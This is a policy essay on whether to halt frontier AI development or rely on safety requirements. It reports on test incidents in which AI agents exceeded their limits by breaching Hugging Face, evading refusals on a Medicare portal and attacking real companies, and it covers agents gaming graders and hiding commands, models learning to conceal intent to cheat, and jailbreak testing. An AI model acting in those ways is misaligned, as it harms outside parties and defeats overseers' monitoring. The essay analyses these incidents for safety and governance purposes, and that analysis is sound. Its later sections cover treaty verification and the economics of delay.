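Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong (21%), compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The difference may exaggerate how often Mythos 5 starts such conduct, because later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left.

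### Faults in the surroundings and faults in the model

In each case, people made mistakes in setting up or supervising the test, and a model also did something its developers did not want.

| Case | Fault in the surroundings | Fault in the model's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Flaws in a shared service; impossible tasks; alarms that did not stop the test | Agents joined an attack that their own reasoning described as outside their task |
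| Anthropic's tests | Open internet access, which the instructions denied | One model continued after recognising that its target was real |
| Medicare portal | Missing safeguards and a weakness in the portal | The agent worked around repeated refusals on a task that required no hacking |
| AISI's exercise | Open internet access; no live monitoring; some faulty tasks | An agent tried to deceive real people, which nobody had asked it to do |

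Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to believe their targets were simulated. This explanation is fair for much of what happened, but less convincing for the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real and carried on. In two of those runs, it did so after reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

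Faulty tasks also explain much of the misbehavior. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A model given an impossible problem and plenty of time is more likely to look for a way around it. AISI found the same tendency, but some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

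The two kinds of fault are connected, because mistakes in a training exercise can shape a model's later conduct. OpenAI found that some exercises had accidentally rewarded models for getting around obstacles. In one, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive score. Unauthorised probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both increased over at least one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such causes and judge whether a developer's planned fixes would address them.

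If the surroundings are at fault, a law can require secure test sites, live monitoring and prompt reporting, all of which engineers largely know how to provide. Better isolation also limits the damage when the model is at fault, but it doesn't change what the model attempts, and it has to improve with every more capable model. Faults in the model therefore give more support to conditions on training. The AI Kill Switch Act would do little about either problem, since it exempts incidents in structured testing and would probably cover none of these four cases.

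### Which safeguards have improved

After the attack, OpenAI tested whether its product safeguards would have made a difference. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its products reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

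These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, knowing which incident it was trying to catch. Even a large reduction in the rate of attacks may not be sufficient when a company runs very many agents. If 1% of 50,000 agents would attack an outside system, a hundredfold improvement would reduce the number from 500 to five. Five might still be enough to cause harm, because agents can share what they find. At Hugging Face, one agent discovered 14 users' credentials and posted them for all the other agents.

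An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June they received an alert, understood roughly what was happening and let the test continue. In response, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. This rule may prove as important as the better monitoring, but it will be hard to maintain if false alarms often interrupt expensive work.

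There is some evidence that newer models behave better. Of the three models in Anthropic's incidents, only the most recent stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases. AISI's results are another reason for caution, because Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 and was responsible for nearly all the misconduct AISI found.

Researchers may also be able to fix known faults faster. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers (AI models that carry out research themselves) had mitigated all ten of the failures they were assigned. If such results hold up more widely, safety work could speed up along with work on capabilities. But someone has to identify a failure before automated researchers can be assigned to it, and much of the behavior in these incidents surprised the people running the tests.

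Safeguards against misuse have a better record. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts tried to find a universal jailbreak for each, meaning a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biology. This took them about ten minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one. They found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. Seven hours of expert work would deter many casual users but probably not a determined group, and anyone who finds a jailbreak can publish it.

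Progress against misuse is weak evidence of progress in controlling the models themselves, because these filters block requests from people. The testers had switched the filters off for the hacking tests, and a request for research on medical spending would have contained nothing for a filter to block.

### Models that are harder to monitor

OpenAI's plan after the attack depends heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company is extending this monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. This choice makes sense because the agents that tried to fool the automated graders wrote openly about doing so, which made it much easier for investigators to work out what had happened.

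Monitoring written reasoning may work less well on newer models. In its November proposal for industry standards, OpenAI acknowledged that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so it wants working monitoring to be a condition for building stronger ones. If the written reasoning becomes less informative, the company will be less able to detect problems and will lose some of the evidence it would need after an incident.

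Training can make a model's misbehaviour harder to detect. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. The model learned to leave out the intention but continued to cheat. Developers therefore have to train models not to misbehave without teaching them to hide it.

Agents may also tamper with the record of their actions. Wijk and his co-authors found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records, but the difference should be explained because incident reviewers need to know which record to trust. Both investigations suggest that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found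 little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

OpenAI is responding by relying less on any one protection. It now requires high-risk tests to run behind two separate layers of network isolation, and it is adding sensors to detect suspicious activity on the machines, regardless of what the model writes.

Several safeguards are much safer than one if they fail independently. Three independent safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in 1,000. But if the same skill defeats all of them, the combination may be little better than a single safeguard. Before July, OpenAI's sandbox and its internet restrictions appeared to be separate protections, but the shared service offered a way around both.

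### Two readings of the same record

These events offer much support to people who would rely on safety requirements. The damage was limited, and investigators found specific causes that engineers can correct. Organisations also learned from one another. Anthropic found its three incidents because OpenAI had published its own, and AISI has since tightened its rules on internet access. Ordinary defences sometimes worked, including Hugging Face's detection tools and a maintainer who distrusted unfamiliar code. On this view, the incidents were warnings that researchers could learn from and would not have received under a halt.

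Supporters of a halt point out that many warnings went unheeded. OpenAI learned of a serious compromise on 5 July, repaired it and lost control again within three days. AISI writes that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The agents were fairly easy to investigate because they wrote down their plans and left thousands of messages. If experienced organisations missed agents that made so little effort to hide from people, they may well miss a more capable system that does hide, and the consequences could then be irreversible.

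The case for slowing down relies on the time that learning takes.

| Case | First known event | When the developer or tester recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 July, when agents reached the internet | 20 July | 12 days |
| Anthropic's tests | April, for the earliest incident | 24 July | About three months |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

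After finding a problem, the developer has to understand it and correct the next model's training. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic released two sets of frontier models about seven weeks apart. A company that takes three months to discover a fault may by then have built another model with the same fault. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the incidents, which suggests they too thought they needed more time.

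On the evidence so far, organisations do learn from these failures, but often more slowly than they build new models. That supports stricter rules for testing and, to a lesser extent, a slower pace of development. The evidence doesn't establish that control must fail, because many of the mistakes were basic and a more careful organisation could have avoided them. The small amount of damage is not very reassuring, because it partly reflects what the agents happened to be looking for, usually a better score or a missing piece of information.

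### What the next models could show

A count of incidents would be a poor guide to whether safeguards are working. OpenAI found many of its cases through a large-scale search of old records that cost more than $500,000 a day, so a rising count may only mean that companies are searching more. A falling count could mean that models behave better, hide their conduct better or come from companies that disclose less. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on a dormant German website. The public learned of the posts from outside researchers and the press, and OpenAI then promised rules for disclosing such incidents.

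Repeating the same exercise with each new generation would be more informative. An independent tester could correct the faulty tasks in AISI's exercise, replace the internet with a convincing imitation and count how many agents try to go beyond their instructions. If the next model made no attempts in 43 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 7%, well below the 21% for Mythos 5. The tester should count attempts separately from successes, because a fall in attempts would suggest that the models had improved. If attempts held steady while successes fell, that would show only that the isolation had improved.

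The imitation would have to be good enough that a model couldn't tell it was in a test. So testers would also need to measure the monitoring, by planting examples of misconduct among ordinary records and checking how many the monitors find. If the share they found fell from 95% to 85% between model generations, the share they missed would triple, from 5% to 15%.

The case for treating 2026 as a year of useful warnings would be strong if, over the next two or three generations of models, attempts at misconduct became rarer, monitors caught a steady or growing share of planted misconduct, and developers discovered real incidents within hours. The case for stopping before the next generation would become much stronger if monitors caught a smaller share with each generation, or if the same kinds of failure returned after developers said they had corrected them. It would be stronger still if outsiders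 kept finding incidents before the developers did.

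## Whether restrictions could be enforced and what they would slow

Halting AI development before the next generation of models would achieve little if developers could continue in secret or in another country. The most detailed plans for preventing this come from researchers at MIRI, which favours a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) builds on that draft and examines what would leave governments unable to restrain AI.

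### How a halt would work

Under the treaty, governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. Each government would apply these rules at home and let rival governments check that it is complying. People could keep using existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous.

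The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto the decisions of its technical body. Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to show its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models, including those whose weights are already public, would have a separate limit of 10^23 operations.

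These limits are strict. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its 2024 model V3, three times the proposed maximum. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests an initial ceiling of 10^25, and two other proposals would allow up to 10^27. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

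The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

### What inspectors would check

Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a declared facility. Each country would also have to give the coalition a register of the chips, update it at least every 90 days, and announce any transfer two weeks ahead. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

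Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check that the results match. If they still couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Monitoring hardware inside the chips would be less intrusive, but in 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave it their lowest readiness rating, which is for technology without a working prototype.

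New chips are easier to track than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the specialised memory. Inspectors could therefore watch a small number of factories, and governments could shut down any that refused inspection.

### What could be hidden

The weakest part of the plan is finding chips that companies have already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who wrote the paper, think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's search for the largest data centres located only 15% of the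 chips.

Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100 chips, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. If speed scaled with the number of chips, 100 would take about four months and 1,000 about 12 days.

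| Size of cluster | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | Legal without monitoring | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 H100s | Fits in a container | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Usually visible to satellites | 28 hours | 4 months |
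| 100,000 H100s | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 12 days |

Real clusters would take longer because large ones lose some efficiency. Even so, a secret project could exceed the treaty's limit with 100 chips that nobody is likely to find. The resulting model would probably be weaker than many that people already use. To train a model with 10^26 operations within a few months, the project would need a site large enough to spot by satellite. Verification would therefore be fairly good at catching a secret frontier model, but it would probably miss smaller violations.

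A government that tried hard to conceal a site might do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also caution that their estimate of what satellites can detect comes from one public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

Inspections also depend on governments being willing to request them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no member has ever demanded one.

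### Whether limits on compute would slow research

Verification gets harder as algorithms improve. If the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Barnett cites estimates of up to a factor of 60 a year, which would shorten this to about 14 months. Small hidden clusters could then train models as capable as today's largest.

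A limit on chips might by itself slow this progress, since researchers need chips to test ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

He used the results to compare FLOP caps with hardware caps. A FLOP cap limits how many operations a researcher may use over a period, for example 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the combined computing power of the chips a researcher may have. ZeRO, a technique that spreads a model across many chips, took hardly any operations to develop but used hardware as powerful as about 50 H100s. A hardware cap of eight H100s would have blocked it, but a FLOP cap would not have.

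Researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if they had been limited to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Losing half the innovations could mean losing more or less than half the progress, because the count gives every innovation equal weight. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold. Its inventors developed it on one machine with eight chips that were much less powerful than today's, so neither cap would have stopped it.

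The study estimates computing from published papers, which leave out failed experiments and often the later work of checking an idea at scale, so the true amounts were higher. But researchers under a cap would use their chips more carefully, so they might achieve more than its figures suggest. The study also leaves out post-training, which has become more important since. The computing used per innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would use 10^24 operations, and caps might slow research more than they would have in the past.

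The draft treaty therefore bans some research directly. It would permit work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, but not on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, auditors stationed inside AI companies, and software that scans a company's code and reports only violations. Many of these checks focus on people because nobody can reliably find a cluster of eight H100 chips.

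Restrictions on AI research may be practical to enforce while only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative. The measures he lists include sting operations, lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' computers. Such intrusive measures would give some support to Belrose's fear that enforcement could become oppressive. If AI models take over the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer could report it.

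### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible. He considers four reversible, such as governments refusing foreign inspections, and six difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to untracked owners and better methods for training one model across many small sites.

Five developments would be almost impossible to undo: continued algorithmic progress, a new and cheaper way of building AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the public release or theft of one, and the release of a model that can survive without human help. Creating a dangerous model matters even if the company keeps it private, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model and only a few to run it. The weights of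 the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

Barnett gives no date for any of this. He argues that there is no clear point of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it, so they should act early. That argument would have applied equally well five years ago, and a government can't use it to decide how much to sacrifice. It is a stronger argument for the modest preparations he recommends, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and requiring companies to report what their models can do.

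His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that can substantially help build a directly harmful successor. Companies already use their models to speed up research, so if that research leads to a dangerous system within a few generations, current models may turn out to have met the definition.

### Who would have to stop

A common objection to a halt is that development would move to whoever didn't stop. The strength of this objection depends on who takes part in the halt.

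| Who stops | Nearest developers free to continue | Time for them to catch up | What enforcement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its American rivals | A few months | The company's own decision |
| The United States | Chinese companies | About six months | National law and inspections |
| The United States and China | Developers in other countries | Perhaps a couple of years | Mutual inspections and control of chip exports |
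| Nearly every country | Secret or illegal projects | Unknown | Inspections and penalties worldwide |

The first estimate comes from Amodei's account of the gap between American companies. The next two come from Scher and colleagues, who used comparisons of models from October 2025. Later assessments are similar but less precise. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that publicly available models trail the leaders by months at most. After the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, said China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

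These gaps measure how long a rival would need to reach the point where the leader stopped, but not how fast it would advance after that. A follower can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs, but both help less once it has caught up. A six-month gap is therefore a serious objection to stopping for someone who fears losing a military advantage to China. For someone who fears superintelligence, how much longer China would take to build it alone matters more, and no one has a good estimate of that.

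Open weights make it easier for AI development to move to countries without restrictions, because a developer anywhere can start from a capable model without paying for pretraining. They also make a ban in one country less effective, since people there could download foreign models.

Access to chips affects how quickly a rival can advance. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 but has repeatedly changed the rules. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed. Barnett reports that chips continue to spread to more countries through smuggling and legal sales. Export controls limit large training runs more than they limit research, much of which needs few chips.

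The controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, whereas a treaty needs China's consent. Scher and colleagues would use the controls to give countries a reason to join a treaty, by letting members buy chips under supervision and denying chips to everyone else.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make such a treaty an aim of American policy, but the agreement the US and China have reached so far doesn't limit what either country may build. After the September summit, they announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". In Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, a Chinese spokesperson says only that Beijing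 "respects the US side's wording".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This could help future inspectors, who would need common tests. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. No US federal law requires this. McGuire thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

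### What happens when a pause ends

Even if everyone obeyed a pause, AI capabilities might jump suddenly when it ended, as Belrose and other critics feared in 2023. Critics call the chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause an overhang.

If governments stopped only large training runs for two years, chip production and research on algorithms could continue. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, a ninefold gain over the pause, a developer could then train a model with the equivalent of 90 times as much computing as before. If the supply of chips stayed constant, the increase would be ninefold. If algorithms also improved at half the usual rate, it would be threefold.

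Without a pause, developers would probably have made the same 90-fold increase over those two years. The pause would remove the intermediate models without making the final one more capable. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much researchers learn from existing models in the meantime.

For a large jump to occur, factories must keep making chips and researchers must keep finding better methods. Investors must also keep funding both before companies can train the models that would repay them. Investors might do this because companies also need chips to run existing models. The government must also lift the limit all at once. If it instead raised the limit threefold every six months, developers would need at least two years to use up a 90-fold increase.

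The argument is therefore strong against a short pause that restricts only training, such as the one in the 2023 letter, but weaker against a halt that also limits chips and research. The draft treaty lets the coalition cap annual chip production, mainly so that no country can withdraw and build superintelligence before others can respond. Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, a global moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival governments could verify it easily because chip factories are few, large and fragile. But existing chips could still be used for any purpose, and the world would lose any benefits the unmade chips might have brought.

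### Earlier attempts to restrain a technology

The nearest precedent for a short, conditional pause comes from biology. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its risk. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

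Like AI developers, the scientists at Asilomar faced an unfamiliar danger, and a small group of experts could have a large effect. But their pause in research lasted only months, little money was at stake, and a public agency paid for much of the work. Biologists could also use weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories to test whether the dangers they feared were real. Many people who want to halt AI doubt that experiments on weak models could settle whether more powerful ones are safe.

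The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is closer to what Scher and colleagues propose. It has 191 parties, and inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Supporters give the treaty much of the credit. Sceptics answer that most members never wanted a bomb, and that American and Soviet protection or pressure restrained many of those that did. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so its record is better evidence that inspections can work than that they were decisive.

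The treaty's history also shows the danger of inspecting only what a country declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors discovered the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Their agency then sought wider powers, which not every country has accepted. An AI treaty would face the same problem with undeclared chips.

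AI should be easier to control than nuclear weapons in one respect. Belfield found that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. This weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, at least for training large models. But a model's weights, unlike uranium, can be copied, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, while a halt to AI would require the leading powers to restrain themselves first.

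In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, while officials worked out how to judge the risks. It halted 21 projects but later exempted about half of them. In December 2017 it ended the pause and began requiring a special review of proposals for such experiments. The pause gave officials time to create an approval process, which was also the purpose of the "regulatory" pause in the 2023 AI debate. The process didn't settle the dispute, and in May 2025 Trump ordered another suspension of funding.

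The government could easily impose the virus pause because it was funding the work, but the pause did not bind privately funded laboratories or researchers abroad. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so withholding public money would hardly slow it.

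## What delay costs and what the extra time buys

Even a pause that every country enforced would delay the benefits of AI. The wait is worthwhile only if safety work lowers the risk enough to make up for that delay.

### The trade-off in numbers

A simple formula, offered purely as an illustration, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a developer could build a very powerful system today, with a probability *p* of irreversible catastrophe. Safety work lowers that probability at a rate *k* for each year of delay. Each year also costs a share *c* of the good outcome, including losses from other risks in the meantime, such as pandemics that better AI might have helped prevent. After *t* years, the expected value, as a share of what a safe system would be worth today, is:

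expected value = e^(−*ct*) × (1 − *p* × e^(−*kt*))

In the first year, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by about *p* × *k*. It also costs a share *c* of the good outcome, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. A short delay therefore pays when:

*p* × *k* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If *p* is 10% and *c* is 1%, delay raises the expected value only if *k* exceeds 9% a year. If *k* is 35%, the best delay is a little over three and a half years, which lowers the risk from 10% to under 3% and raises the expected value from 90% to about 94%. If *k* is 5%, it is best not to delay, because waiting a year would add half a percentage point to the expected value by lowering the risk but subtract almost a whole point through the delay itself.

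In general, the best delay is ln[*p*(*k* + *c*)/*c*]/*k* years, or none if that number is negative.

| Risk today (*p*) | *k* = 5%, *c* = 1% | *k* = 35%, *c* = 1% | *k* = 5%, *c* = 0.1% | *k* = 35%, *c* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None | 5 months | 5.6 years |
| 10% | None | 3.7 years | 33 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 22 years | 8.3 years | 65 years | 15 years |

*k* and *c* matter as much as *p*, today's risk, though people usually argue about *p*. If *p* is 10%, the best delay ranges from nothing to 33 years, depending on *k* and *c*. Waiting should end when the risk falls to *c*/(*k* + *c*), which doesn't depend on *p*. Two people who agreed that *k* is 35% and *c* is 1% would both build once the risk fell to 2.8%, however much they disagreed about the risk today.

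The formula assumes a constant *k*, but critics of a pause expect little safety progress without new models to study. If a pause created an overhang or moved development to less careful companies, *k* could be negative. The formula also assigns no value to a world without the system, so a permanent ban can never be the best option under it.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) compared the danger of building superintelligence with the dangers of waiting. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, since better techniques may persuade such people to go ahead sooner.

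### Lives lost by waiting

The value of *c* depends on whose interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If building it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so when *x* is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

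The 97% figure is the risk at which average life expectancy breaks even, which does not mean people should accept a risk that high. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, and his later calculations allow for this reluctance.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also supports waiting in some cases. According to its tables, if the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If safety work removes 50% a year, the best delay is 2.6 years, and if it removes only 1%, developers should not wait. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. Discounting future years of life by 3% annually lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years, because the extra centuries of life then count for less.

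These waits are too short because Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year. Under that assumption, a life expectancy of 40 years means that 2.5% of people die annually. The actual rate is less than 0.8% of the world's population (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people are fairly young. With a *c* of 0.8%, the formula above gives a delay of about ten years instead of eight months, or somewhat less because today's population would age during the wait.

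He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of full deployment, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying. He would also let test results determine the length of the pause, so that developers deployed sooner if the system kept passing and later if it kept failing.

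This is close to the "surgical" pause from the 2023 debate. It depends on keeping a finished system contained while researchers study it, but OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to contain much weaker agents in 2026. If a system can escape during the pause, much of the danger comes before deployment.

Bostrom adds that someone who is old or seriously ill gains more from early AI than a healthy 20-year-old, who has time to wait. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually choose an earlier date. He doesn't treat any of this as a policy recommendation, partly because an attempted pause could go wrong. For example, a national-security exemption might push development into the military, or an early pause that seemed pointless might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered.

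The largest omission from Bostrom's calculation is future generations. If their lives count, extinction would destroy far more than the lives of people alive today, while a delay of a few years would lose only a tiny share of a very long future. The value of *c* would then fall towards the annual risk that something other than AI destroys that future. Bostrom cites his 2003 work, which shows that even very long delays can be best on this view if they reduce the risk of extinction. He leaves that calculation for later, so the short delays he arrives at apply only if future generations are set aside.

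Some people reject Bostrom's conclusion without appealing to the interests of the unborn. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as accelerationist and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chance of reaching 65. Bostrom's assumptions imply that a man of Häggström's age should be more impatient for superintelligence than most people, so the two probably disagree about how large the risk is or how much safety work could reduce it.

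### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) considers AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, which Markus Academy (2023) summarises, a planner chooses how many years to use AI. More years mean higher consumption and a greater chance of extinction. The planner picks the number of years that maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the satisfaction people get from what they consume.

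Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year with a 1% annual risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their current yearly income. If every doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years and then stop. Incomes rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much satisfaction as the one before, the best choice is to stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%, because people who are already comfortable gain too little from more income to justify risking their lives.

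People may have a reason to accept some risk of extinction from AI in exchange for better health. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, from a Stanford economics institute, quotes Jones as saying that if AI halved death rates as well as raising incomes, the acceptable risk would jump from 4% to 25% or more. Extra income matters less as people get richer, but when they could also live longer, they are trading one risk of death for another. So a forecast about medicine, which nobody can yet check, can change the acceptable risk more than a forecast about growth. The simplest model leaves out later generations, and including them would make extinction a much greater loss.

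The basic model leaves out the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) adds it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code, which had settled on answers that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the corrected results, some pause is best in certain cases. Results that depend this much on the search method are a weak basis for choosing exactly how many months to pause.

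Governments could also try to raise *k* by paying for more safety research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) lists a separate paper on how much to spend. When US agencies assess regulations, they typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth over $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. This supports a large budget only if the spending actually reduces the risk.

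Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a less extreme case, in which a new technology might cause serious social damage and people learn about the danger over time. They find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to slow adoption, because any damage would be greater. Companies adopt the technology too fast when they don't bear all the damage.

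Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the preferred policy in the paper it covers combines a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors. Such limits slow the adoption of AI, but a company could still develop more capable models internally. The paper's published summary mentions neither future generations nor the lives that earlier AI might save, so the paper is better evidence about ordinary economic harms than about extinction.

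The case for gradual adoption also depends on how people learn about harms. Waiting gives researchers time to find harms that can be discovered in a laboratory, but slow adoption delays the discovery of harms that become visible only when many people use a product. Legal caution can also discourage useful inventions. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

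### What a year of safety work might achieve

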